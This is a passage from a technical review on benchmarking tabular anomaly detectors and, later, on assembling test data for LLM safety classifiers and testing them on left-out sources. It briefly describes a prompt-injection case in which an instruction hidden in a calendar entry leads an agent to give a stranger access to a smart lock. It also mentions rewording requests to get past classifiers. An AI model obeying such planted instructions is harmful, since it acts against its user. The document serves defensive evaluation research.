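| GOAD | 10.98 / 11.31 | 11.27 / 11.48 | 11.23 / 11.44 |

On the real datasets in OddBench and OvRBench, the first four detectors are within 0.75 ranks of each other by either measure. The large gaps are on SynBench, where OutFormer, EGMM and TabPFN-OD are well ahead of DTE-NP.

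The one-class SVM does much better in Ding and colleagues' study than in Emmott and colleagues'. Its mean rank by AP on the real datasets is 6.7, close to kNN's 6.6, even though Ding and colleagues averaged its results over 16 settings. This supports Emmott and colleagues' suspicion that its poor results in their study came from their settings and not from the method.

Neural networks trained separately on each dataset mostly did worse than the classical detectors. On OddBench datasets with fewer than 100 columns, the average rank was 9.46 for these networks and 6.85 for classical methods. With more than 100 columns, the averages were closer, at 8.74 and 7.04. Some of the gap comes from the randomly drawn settings, which for GOAD can mean training for only one pass through the data. An experienced user would probably get better results from these networks, though without labels it is hard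 to know which settings are better.

One entry also looks like a mistake. On OvRBench, DTE-C and another neural network, ICL, have identical mean ranks, win rates and rescaled scores by both measures. This is very unlikely for two different methods on 756 datasets, so one method's results may have been copied to the other.

### Why Isolation Forest does so much worse in MacrOData

Isolation Forest was the best existing detector in Bershtman and Cohen's contaminated-training test, but its mean rank in MacrOData is 9.56 out of 14. The two studies compared different numbers of detectors, so the next table converts mean ranks to win rates. Each row changes something from the row above.

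| Comparison | Isolation Forest's win rate |
|---|---|
| Bershtman and Cohen, contaminated training, ROC AUC | 64% |
| The same datasets with clean training | 56% |
| MacrOData's real datasets, clean training, ROC AUC | 51% |
| The same datasets by AP | 45% |
| All of MacrOData's public datasets by AP | 34% |

The first drop is due to the training regime. Isolation Forest's small samples protect it against contamination, but that protection doesn't help when the training data are clean. In both studies, kNN does better than Isolation Forest on clean training data.

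The second drop is harder to explain because the datasets, the other detectors and the settings all change at once. Isolation Forest's own settings are unlikely to explain much of it. Ding and colleagues averaged over nine combinations of 50 to 200 trees and samples of 64 to 256 items, and found that the choice made fairly little difference. But their largest sample was much smaller than the 2,048 items that Emmott and colleagues preferred, so larger samples might have helped.

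Switching from ROC AUC to AP lowers the win rate again. This suggests that Isolation Forest ranks the items reasonably well overall but places too many normal ones near the top.

Adding SynBench causes the largest drop. In the paper that introduced OutFormer, Ding and colleagues report average ROC AUCs for Isolation Forest and kNN on each of SynBench's five data generators. Isolation Forest trails kNN by less than two points on the two generators based on chains of cause and effect, and by 11 to 17 points on the others. Its worst result is on anomalies that violate the relations between columns, where it scores 0.677 and kNN scores 0.849.

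Isolation Forest splits on one column at a time, so it has trouble detecting items whose values are ordinary individually but unusual in combination. SynBench contains many such items. Even the copula anomalies that Ding and colleagues describe as extreme get unremarkable values, between the 10th and 30th or the 70th and 90th percentiles of a column. For the Gaussian mixtures, the generator inflates the variance in some columns and then mixes all the columns, so the deviation no longer lies along any single column.

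Only the change of training regime and the switch to AP hold the datasets and detectors fixed, and taking the steps in a different order would somewhat change how much of the drop is attributed to each. Still, MacrOData gives a user with contaminated data little reason to abandon Isolation Forest. Running the same 14 detectors on MacrOData's real datasets with contaminated training data would be a more direct test.

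### How much of OutFormer's lead carries over to real data

All four developers of OutFormer also built MacrOData, which is a reason to check the result but not to dismiss it. The data and most of the results are public.

SynBench is the main problem because its generators have almost the same settings as those used to train OutFormer. Ding and colleagues trained OutFormer on 1,500 batches of 1,000 synthetic datasets. Both sets of generators use mixtures of one to five Gaussian components and inflate variances by a factor of 5 to 10. Both build causal chains from networks with three to five layers of 20 to 40 nodes, and break or reverse each link with a probability of 0.1. The copula anomalies also use the same ranges. In the OutFormer paper, Ding and colleagues call SynBench "800 in-distribution datasets from our priors".

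The SynBench datasets are new draws from the generators OutFormer was trained on, so it can't have memorised them. But its results there show how well it learned its training task, and no user's data will come from these generators. Training on a generator can greatly improve a detector's scores on data from it. On copula anomalies that violate the relations between columns, an earlier network trained only on Gaussian mixtures had an average ROC AUC of 0.862, barely above kNN's 0.849. The same network reached 0.994 when trained on that type of anomaly.

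This advantage does not always show up in the ranks. OutFormer's mean rank is 1.34 on SynBench's Gaussian mixtures but 6.76 on the datasets with broken or reversed causal links. Even Isolation Forest averages 0.964 on the causal datasets, so the ranks there depend on tiny differences in score.

On real data, which detector ranks best depends on the measure. By AP, OutFormer is significantly better than every other detector on OddBench, but on OvRBench it is not significantly better than EGMM (p = 0.255), which has the better mean rank. By ROC AUC, OutFormer is not significantly better than DTE-NP on OddBench (p = 0.58), and on OvRBench it is one of five detectors that perform about equally well. Averaged over both collections, DTE-NP has the best mean rank by ROC AUC, at 5.65 compared with 5.90 for OutFormer.

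ADBench is a partly independent test of OutFormer. Other researchers assembled it, but Ding and colleagues also used it to compare versions of OutFormer, although they say they tuned the training schedule on synthetic data. Among 12 detectors compared on ADBench by ROC AUC, OutFormer had the best mean rank (4.02), followed by TabPFN-OD (4.74) and kNN (5.05). Its advantage over three detectors was not significant at the 0.05 threshold Ding and colleagues use (p = 0.06 against kNN and DTE-NP, and 0.12 against TabPFN-OD), although they write that it significantly outperforms all the others.

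The treatment of settings also favours OutFormer. It runs in one configuration, averaging 50 passes over different samples of rows and columns, while MacrOData's results for nearest-neighbour methods average over 5 to 100 neighbours. In an earlier comparison on ADBench, which Ding and colleagues reproduce, kNN's mean rank worsened from 9.0 with five neighbours to 11.1 when averaged over several values. Five may have been a lucky choice, but a difference of that size could easily cancel a lead of half a rank.

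OutFormer is therefore among the leading detectors on real tables with clean training data, and it is fast and needs no tuning. The evidence doesn't support Ding and colleagues' stronger claim that pretrained models are now the dominant approach. OutFormer also handles only 1,000 rows and 100 columns at a time. On OddBench datasets with more than 100 columns, its mean rank was 6.75, worse than TabPFN-OD's 5.25.

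### Which findings recur, and where a user might start

Ding and colleagues chose detectors for MacrOData by taking the top two from each of several earlier studies. Six of these were general comparisons, including ADBench and two by Emmott and colleagues. Isolation Forest was in the top two in four of the six, LOF in three, kNN in two, and the one-class SVM, CBLOF and EGMM in one each. *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2016), by Campos and colleagues, was also among the six. It tested 12 detectors on 23 datasets, and its top two were kNN and LOF.

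No neural network reached the top two in any of the six comparisons, though most of the comparisons, unlike ADBench, tested none. The neural networks on Ding and colleagues' list were included because of papers that introduced new detectors, in most cases the listed network itself. On time series, large networks also had no significant advantage over simpler methods under TSB-AD's stricter evaluation.

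For training data that may contain anomalies, Isolation Forest is a sensible first choice, particularly if many columns may be irrelevant. For clean data, a nearest-neighbour detector that averages distances is a better first choice. EGMM is worth trying on either kind of data if the table has few columns and all of them matter, but it is slow on large tables. Anyone with clean data and a graphics processor can easily add OutFormer.

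None of these choices is sure to work well on a particular dataset. OutFormer's mean rank on OddBench is 5.43, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so it often finishes in the lower half. A user can run two or three detectors that work differently and have an expert examine the items each one ranks highest, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample may include anomalies that every detector missed, and even a few confirmed anomalies make it possible to use semi-supervised detectors.

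## Assembling test data for safety classifiers

Developers use safety classifiers to block harmful requests before they reach a language model, or harmful responses before they reach the user. Most of these classifiers are language models trained further for this task. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

Much of what applies to comparing anomaly detectors also applies to safety classifiers. Harmful requests are usually rare in everyday use and range from fraud to self-harm, and researchers compare classifiers on a few convenient datasets. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses only three in a comparison made with NVIDIA, which develops safety classifiers. The datasets can also be related. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another classifier, describes the SafeRLHF dataset as a "sibling project" of BeaverTails,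 so results on the two are not independent evidence.

Safety classifiers differ from anomaly detectors in ways that affect the choice of test data. They usually learn from labelled examples, so they may recognise harm similar to those examples but miss other kinds. People also try to get past them by rewording blocked requests, so a fixed test set gradually becomes outdated.

The last difference is that someone has to define harm. Whether a card was stolen doesn't depend on the bank's rules, but whether a chatbot may discuss a patient's symptoms depends on who runs it. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnoses. A classifier trained to block all critical medical questions would be wrong for this company, even if it did well on a test set that used the same strict rule.

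### Why "harmful" means different things in different datasets

Datasets differ in what their labels describe. ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, labels only the user's input, while BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer. A dangerous question followed by a polite refusal can therefore be labeled harmful in ToxicChat and harmless in BeaverTails. ToxicChat also marks attempts to trick the model separately from toxicity, as *RSafe* (2025) notes, so a researcher has to decide whether a harmless-sounding trick counts as harmful.

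The datasets also differ in who labelled them. According to *GSPR* (2025), a team of 12 labelled NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, while GPT-4 labelled WildGuard's data and people checked 500 of the items.

Careful labellers working with the same unit can still follow different policies on what counts as harmful. Suppose a dataset has 400 clearly harmful prompts, 400 clearly harmless ones and 200 borderline ones. A classifier that gets every clear case right and flags all the borderline prompts has an F1 of 100% if the labellers marked those prompts as harmful. If they marked them as harmless, the same classifier has 200 false alarms and an F1 of 80%.

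Differences of about this size occur in practice. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier that labels each item safe, unsafe or controversial. The user decides whether to treat controversial items as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). The table gives the largest version's F1 on prompts, in percent.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
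| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Mean of all seven prompt test sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The last row is calculated from the published results. The Qwen Team reports a mean of 90.0 by taking the better mode for each test set, which puts Qwen3Guard three points ahead of the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard would be slightly behind. The two modes are meant to let users who know their own policy choose one in advance. But choosing the mode by its F1 on each test set uses the test labels, and the rivals' scores did not benefit from such a choice.

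For responses, Qwen3Guard leads in both modes, with means of 83.6 and 82.4 compared with 79.9 for WildGuard. The Qwen Team found that labels are more consistent across datasets for responses than for prompts. The team suggests that some dataset makers accept a borderline prompt because they trust the model to answer it safely, while others want to stop the prompt before it reaches the model. Both policies are reasonable, and an average over datasets with different policies partly measures how many of them share the classifier's.

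### GuardZoo: relabelling nine sources under one policy

One solution is to relabel all the items under a single policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 items from nine public datasets.

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 9,219 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,939 |
| ToxicChat | 4,984 |
| BeaverTails | 4,425 |
| S-Eval | 2,650 |
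| OpenAI Moderation | 1,679 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 1,000 |
| ASSE-Bench | 932 |
| R-Judge | 632 |

They matched the sources' categories with one another, which gave 19 categories of harm. They then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15.

Next, they had three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) label every item as safe or unsafe and name the categories it violated. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both points, which gave labels to 20,133 items, or 62%. Human annotators labeled the other 12,327, using the category definitions and examples from the original datasets. In the final collection, 16,423 items are harmful, and 35% of those fall into more than one category.

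The 38% that went to people doesn't measure how many original labels were wrong, because the models could agree that an item was harmful and still disagree about one of its categories. Mo and colleagues don't report how many of the original safe or unsafe labels changed, or how the ranking of classifiers differs between the old and new labels, so it is hard to say how much the relabelling affects a comparison.

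The procedure may also introduce bias, because people saw only the items on which the models disagreed. If all three models label a harmless question about drugs as harmful, nobody corrects the label. Such shared errors are plausible, since companies train their models on similar text and with similar ideas of safety. These errors would also favour classifiers trained on similar models' labels. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo "human-annotated", but most of its labels came from models alone.

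A researcher could check for this by having people label a random sample of the agreed items without seeing the models' answers. If the labelers found no errors in 300 items, the error rate would probably be below 1%, or fewer than about 200 of the 20,133 items.

Results on GuardZoo suggest that a classifier's score depends heavily on knowing the policy. Mo and colleagues tested eight classifiers before and after training them on part of the collection. Their F1 for harmful items ranged from 25% to 80% before training and from 90% to 91% after. Much of the original difference probably came from unfamiliarity with GuardZoo's labels and formats rather than an inability to recognise harm. However, the training and test items came from the same sources, so the classifiers may also have learned patterns specific to those sources. Only a test on sources left out of training can show whether they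 did.

A single policy also removes information. GuardZoo can show which classifier best follows its 15 categories, but not which would suit someone with a more permissive policy.

### Keeping the item and changing the policy

Another solution is to give the classifier a written policy with each item and test whether its decision changes when the policy does. So far, the most detailed tests of this kind use images.

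*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeEditBench, which pairs harmful images with harmless versions made by an image generator, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled 62 such pairs under five policies. The share of images labelled harmful ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a picture of a kiss.

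*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, with 2,000 items made from 265 images and 28 policies. Each policy covers one of seven kinds of risk in a particular setting. For instance, a medical education policy might allow nudity in an anatomical picture, while a family service's policy would block it. Each item combines an image with seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the correct answer is "unsafe" if any of them prohibits the image.

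To produce the labels, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled each fact. Fixed rules then derived the correct answer from these facts and the policies, so a disputed label can be traced to a particular fact or rule. Of the 265 images, 262 have one correct answer under some policies and the opposite answer under others.

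Their main measure is the *Policy Shift Score*. It is calculated from pairs of items that have the same image and the same risk but different correct answers. The score is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both items right, calculated for each combination of image and risk and then averaged over all combinations. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both items, so it gets only one right in every pair and scores 0%. Independent coin flips would score 25%.

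| Model | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a specialised safety classifier, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its decision correctly. Its F1 is also unimpressive, because flagging every item gives an F1 of 67% if half of the items are harmful.

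Song and colleagues trained their own classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, on the same family of policies that half of the items use. On the other half, which use unfamiliar policies, its F1 falls from 86.8% to 67.0%, below Gemini's 74.2%. Its Policy Shift Score there is still higher than Gemini's, at 70.4% compared with 55.9%, so it is less clear which of the two follows a new policy better.

People who answered the same questions without seeing the labels were right 88% of the time on the familiar policies and 90% on the unfamiliar ones. Some of their errors may be errors in the labels, although all three models had agreed on 97.5% of the facts they recorded. Because each image appears in seven or eight items on average, the results depend on far fewer independent examples than 2,000. The test covers only still images and policies written in English. Its scores may not apply to text, but its design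 does, because a researcher can just as easily keep a prompt fixed and change the policy.

### Overlap with the classifier's training data

Developers often train and test on data from the same sources. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on examples from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They then tested it on six standard datasets, including SafeRLHF and four from the same sources as the training data.

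Training and test data can overlap by containing the same item, as in ADBench. They can also overlap by containing different items that come from the same source and so have the same writing style and labelling policy. A search for duplicates finds only the first kind of overlap.

The second kind probably explains part of a pattern in the Qwen Team's results. NVIDIA's classifier NemoGuard beats WildGuard by 6.1 points on prompts from NVIDIA's own dataset, Aegis 2.0, but loses to it by 7.3 points on prompts from WildGuard's test set. The next table, from Pham and colleagues, shows similar results (F1 in percent) for classifiers that judge the actions of AI agents or compliance with a given policy.

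| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |

Each of the first three classifiers does best on its home test set, the one made by its own developers or by a team that shares members with them. This doesn't mean anyone cheated, because people who care about a particular problem tend to build both a test and a classifier for it. But a comparison that includes the home set of only one classifier favours that classifier. The researcher can leave home sets out, or report each classifier's mean with and without its home set.

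Combining public datasets does not remove the problem. GuardZoo contains 6,939 items from WildGuardMix, whose official test set has only 1,725, so most of them must come from the training set. A classifier trained on that set may already have seen them, although some of the labels may have changed. *Poly-Guard* (2025) similarly objects that GuardBench, another combined collection, inherits the limitations of its sources.

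### Harmless lookalikes, attacks, languages and tool calls

A test set should include harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Without them, a classifier that merely reacts to alarming words can score well. XSTest is a widely used set of such prompts, with harmful ones for contrast. *Poly-Guard* creates similar "hard safe" examples by having a model remove the harm from harmful text.

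For its training data, the Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with a harmless lookalike, "How to make a cake". This pair teaches a classifier that "make" is harmless, but the classifier could still flag harmless questions that contain "bomb". A question about making a bath bomb would test for that.

Researchers should report the false positive rate on harmless lookalikes separately, because F1 does not count the harmless items a classifier correctly lets through. Accuracy can be misleading too. In tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, a Llama model with a simple prompt had 84% accuracy on XSTest but an F1 of only 33%, because it missed most of the few harmful items. They also used a set of 50 successful attacks, all of them harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have 100% accuracy on that set.

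*Poly-Guard* points out that several attack collections were made to test language models, not safety classifiers. A strange string of characters that overrides a chatbot's training may be easy for a classifier to spot. Researchers need attacks aimed at the classifier itself to measure how well it withstands people who adapt to it.

A classifier's results in English are a poor guide to its results in other languages. On prompts from the multilingual dataset RTP-LX, the Qwen Team found that WildGuard's F1 was 93.9% in English but 17.3% in Arabic. ShieldGemma-27B scored lower than WildGuard in English (76.1%) but higher in Arabic (59.8%). Machine-translating English test sets, as the team did for most of its Chinese tests, is an inexpensive way to detect such failures. But translated prompts keep the topics and expressions of the English originals, so they may miss local slang or slurs.

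The form of the input matters as much. An AI agent can use tools, and sometimes only its actions are harmful. In one of GuardZoo's examples, from R-Judge, a user asks an agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. Someone has hidden an instruction in the calendar entry, and the agent obeys it by giving a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. The user's prompt is harmless, so a classifier that reads only prompts cannot detect the harm.

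Classifiers trained on prompts and responses often miss such harm even when they get the full record of the agent's actions. Llama Guard 3, for example, has an F1 of only 7.3% on ATBench, which consists of such records. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 cases as prompts, responses, conversations and records of agents' actions, and trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on them. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8% to 66.4%, while its results on ordinary prompts and responses changed by about a point at most. A weak result on tool calls can therefore reflect an unfamiliar format, but it is still a reason not to use the classifier on tool calls without further training.

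### What to record for each test source

Researchers should keep a separate record for each source, even if they later combine the items. The table shows what each record should contain, with GuardZoo as an example.

| Record | Why it matters | GuardZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, including language and type of input | Related sources are not independent, and results may not carry over to other inputs | Nine public datasets, four of which supply 79% of the items; includes prompts, conversations and agents' actions |
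| Policy and labellers | The same item can be harmful under one policy and harmless under another | 15 categories of harm; three models settled 62% of labels and people the rest |
| Date of the items and of the labels | Old items may be in a classifier's training data and lack recent attacks | Sources published from 2023 onwards, relabelled for a paper of May 2026 |
| Share of harmful items | Precision and F1 depend on it | 50.6% |
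| Known overlap with training data | Familiar items or sources inflate results | Many items from the public training part of WildGuardMix |

If the developers of a classifier don't disclose their training data, the researcher should record its overlap with the test data as unknown, not as absent. The researcher can then check the results against a few hundred new prompts, written and labelled after the classifier's release. If half the test items are harmful, that is a far larger share than most services receive, and anyone setting a threshold for real use has to correct for the difference.

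## Testing safety classifiers on sources they were not trained on

Once deployed, a safety classifier receives prompts from people and programs that contributed nothing to its training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) simulates this by testing the classifier on a dataset left out of its training data. Developers more often pool their datasets and split the prompts at random, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts.

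### How to leave out one source at a time

1. Collect the datasets and convert their labels to "harmful" and "harmless". Treat versions or parts of one source as a single dataset.
2. Set one dataset aside completely, including its official training part.
3. Train the classifier on all the others. Choose its settings with these datasets only, for example by leaving out a second one in turn.
4. Score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
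5. Repeat this until each dataset has had its turn. Seventeen datasets require 17 classifiers.
6. Report the result for each dataset before averaging.

In five-fold cross-validation, the usual alternative, the researcher divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Each part contains about a fifth of every dataset, so the test estimates how well the classifier will do on more prompts from the same sources in the same proportions. Some companies need that estimate because their future prompts will come from the same customers and product as their training data. A company that installs a classifier trained on public datasets cannot assume that its prompts will resemble the training data.

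Some tests leave out only part of a source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one family of attacks at a time but split the harmless prompts at random. Its classifier caught 99.98% of the attacks from the left-out families and raised no false alarms. The harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms on other harmless prompts. The classifier may have learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else, which would catch any new attack.

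A version that takes less compute tests detectors on a fixed set of new sources. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes detectors trained on three datasets and tested on three fixed collections from elsewhere. The researcher trains each detector only once, but the result depends heavily on which sources they reserve for the test.

### The drop from cross-validation to left-out datasets

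In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), an employee of the security company Zenity, applied LODO to 18 datasets. Together they contain 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include direct requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent reads).

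The main classifier was a linear probe, a logistic regression that uses a language model's internal activations on a prompt to predict whether the prompt is harmful. Fomin merged one small dataset into a larger one with the same task, then left each of the resulting 17 datasets out of training in turn.

| Language model | ROC AUC in cross-validation | ROC AUC on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
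| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The results for the other three models are probably somewhat inflated, because Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by how well that layer performed on the left-out datasets.

However, part of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated it. The second column pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, which may use different scales. Suppose one classifier scores a harmful prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, and another scores a harmful prompt 0.4 and a harmless one 0.1. Each orders its own pair correctly, but in the pooled scores the second classifier's harmful prompt ranks below the first classifier's harmless one. One of the four possible pairs is then in the wrong order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. Cross-validation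 mostly avoids this problem because its five classifiers learn from nearly the same mixture of sources.

Accuracy on a single dataset also avoids the problem, and it dropped too. Six datasets have official test splits, and Fomin used these to test a probe trained on prompts from the same source.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy, source in training data | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
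| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of it, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its small drop is uncertain. But the drops of 17 to 25 points on four datasets are far too large to be sampling noise.

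The results on a left-out dataset also depend on the language model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of an agent's tools, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B, although its AUC in cross-validation was above 0.99 with both models.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives a separate example with ordinary safety data. It describes three versions of a classifier called LR-GUARD, each trained on one of three datasets and tested on all three. The table gives F1 in percent.

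| Training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On every test set, the classifier trained on the same source scores highest, 6 to 13 points above the next best. The classifiers average 87 on sources they were trained on and 76 on other sources.

### Recognising the source instead of the harm

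Fomin's explanation starts with the 11 of the 17 datasets that contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. In these datasets, any feature that identifies a prompt's source also identifies its label. For example, every mosscap prompt is harmful and begins with the same instructions to a chatbot guarding a password, so a classifier trained on mosscap only needs to recognise those instructions to label its prompts correctly.

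The same tendency can cause false alarms, as it did with Enron, a dataset of harmless business emails. When Fomin left Enron out of the training data, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of its emails, compared with 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails. Most of the emails that remained in the training data came from LLMail and BIPIA, two collections of injection attacks in which nearly everything is harmful, so the probe may have learned to treat emails as dangerous.

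To test how recognisable the sources are, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Using the raw activations that the main probe reads, it was right 89.1% of the time. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time. A safety classifier could therefore identify the sources, though this test doesn't show that any classifier does so.

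Single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also dropped on mixed ones. It fell by 25 points on jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are harmful, so recognising the source gives no hint of the label. Fomin reports an average drop of 12.5 points over five mixed datasets, but that figure may come from another version of the classifier. The corresponding figure with BIPIA included is 41.1 points, whereas the main probe's accuracies on left-out datasets allow an average drop of at most 26 points, even if its cross-validation accuracy had been perfect.

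A mixed dataset can have its own shortcuts, for instance if its harmful and harmless halves differ in style. But accuracy can also drop for other reasons, such as the left-out dataset containing a kind of attack that no other dataset has, or its makers having defined "harmful" differently. Even a classifier that understood every prompt perfectly would therefore lose some accuracy.

Fomin looked for shortcuts among the 50 autoencoder features with the most weight in the classifier. For 14 of them, leaving out some dataset at least halved the weight or reversed its sign. With other cut-offs, the share of such features ranges from 14% to 56%. Removing all 14 changed the AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

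Seven attempts to close the gap also failed, including penalising the classifier for using information about the source, giving small datasets more weight, and balancing the two labels. They changed the average result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst of the seven removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. This raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin concludes that information about the source and information about harm partly overlap, but notes that the results are consistent with this explanation and do not prove a cause. The search for good settings was not exhaustive, so a better-tuned method might still work.

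### Choosing between two classifiers on 17 datasets

Fomin also compared the linear probe with a small neural network that takes the same activations as input. On left-out datasets, the probe's pooled AUC was 0.912 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.915), clearly better than the network's 0.841 (95% interval 0.839 to 0.843).

The next table shows the accuracy of both on each left-out dataset, in percent, with the threshold at 0.5.

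| Dataset | Prompts | Probe | Network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 63.1 | 60.1 | −3.0 |
| deepset | 546 | 77.7 | 78.4 | +0.7 |
| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 69.1 | 75.6 | +6.5 |
| qualifire | 5,000 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0 |
| safeguard | 8,236 | 96.7 | 97.4 | +0.7 |
| wildjailbreak | 2,210 | 78.6 | 79.6 | +1.0 |
| advbench | 520 | 90.8 | 97.1 | +6.3 |
| harmbench | 400 | 42.8 | 44.8 | +2.0 |
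| injecagent | 1,054 | 98.9 | 100.0 | +1.1 |
| llmail | 9,998 | 71.4 | 45.8 | −25.6 |
| mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4 | 84.4 | +5.0 |
| yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8 | 45.6 | −10.2 |
| 10k_prompts | 9,924 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0 |
| dolly_15k | 10,000 | 99.6 | 99.8 | +0.2 |
| enron | 10,000 | 82.6 | 81.1 | −1.5 |
| openorca | 9,997 | 98.0 | 98.9 | +0.9 |
| softAge | 1,001 | 95.1 | 96.4 | +1.3 |

The network wins on 11 datasets, loses on four and ties on two. A sign test on the 15 datasets without a tie gives p = 0.12. The Wilcoxon test, which also ranks the differences by size, gives a higher p-value, about 0.46, because the two largest differences are both losses for the network.

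This result differs from the pooled AUCs in three choices, one of which is the measure. AUC depends on the whole ordering, so a harmful prompt that scores 0.001 lowers it more than one that scores 0.4, whereas accuracy counts both as misses.

The threshold matters too, because a classifier can rank prompts well and still have low accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of injection detectors, compares groups of detectors by AUC because differences in F1 or false positive rate may reflect only where their thresholds lie. The threshold alone hardly explains the results here, since the network wins on most of the harmful datasets and most of the harmless ones, while a network that simply flagged more prompts would lose on the harmless ones.

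The unit of analysis makes the greatest difference. Pooled AUC gives every pair of a harmful and a harmless prompt the same weight, and in only about 2% of pairs do both prompts come from the same dataset. BIPIA and LLMail together supply half of the harmful prompts, and the network does worse on both. HarmBench supplies less than 1%, but the sign test counts each of these three datasets once.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) avoid pooling by calculating AUC within each left-out group and then averaging the results. This isn't possible for most of Fomin's datasets, because AUC needs both harmful and harmless prompts and those datasets contain only one kind.

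### Intervals over prompts and intervals over sources

Even when accuracy is the only measure, the comparison depends on how it is averaged and which datasets are included. Averaged over all prompts, the probe's accuracy is 81.8% and the network's is 80.1%. If the 105,000 prompts were independent, the 95% interval would extend at most 0.4 points either side of this 1.7-point lead, so the probe would be significantly better. Averaged over datasets, the probe leads by 0.9 points, and an interval based on the 17 differences runs from −2.9 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. Without LLMail, the network would lead by about 0.7 points on both averages.

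The narrow interval describes the results to expect on new prompts from these 17 sources. For prompts from other sources, the wide interval is the relevant one, because more prompts from LLMail wouldn't help predict whether the next source will resemble it.

Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the 17 differences are not fully independent. Any two of the classifiers share 15 of their 16 training datasets. The 17 datasets are also not a random sample of all the sources a classifier might be used on.

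Published confidence intervals usually describe performance on new prompts from the same sources. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their own detector on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They take their main result from random folds, each with an F1 between 98.5% and 98.7%, and use leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing only as an additional check. They calculate intervals by resampling the prompts 10,000 times while keeping the number from each source fixed, so the intervals leave out variation between sources. In their LODO check, the detector did much worse on one benchmark of role-playing prompts than on the average source.

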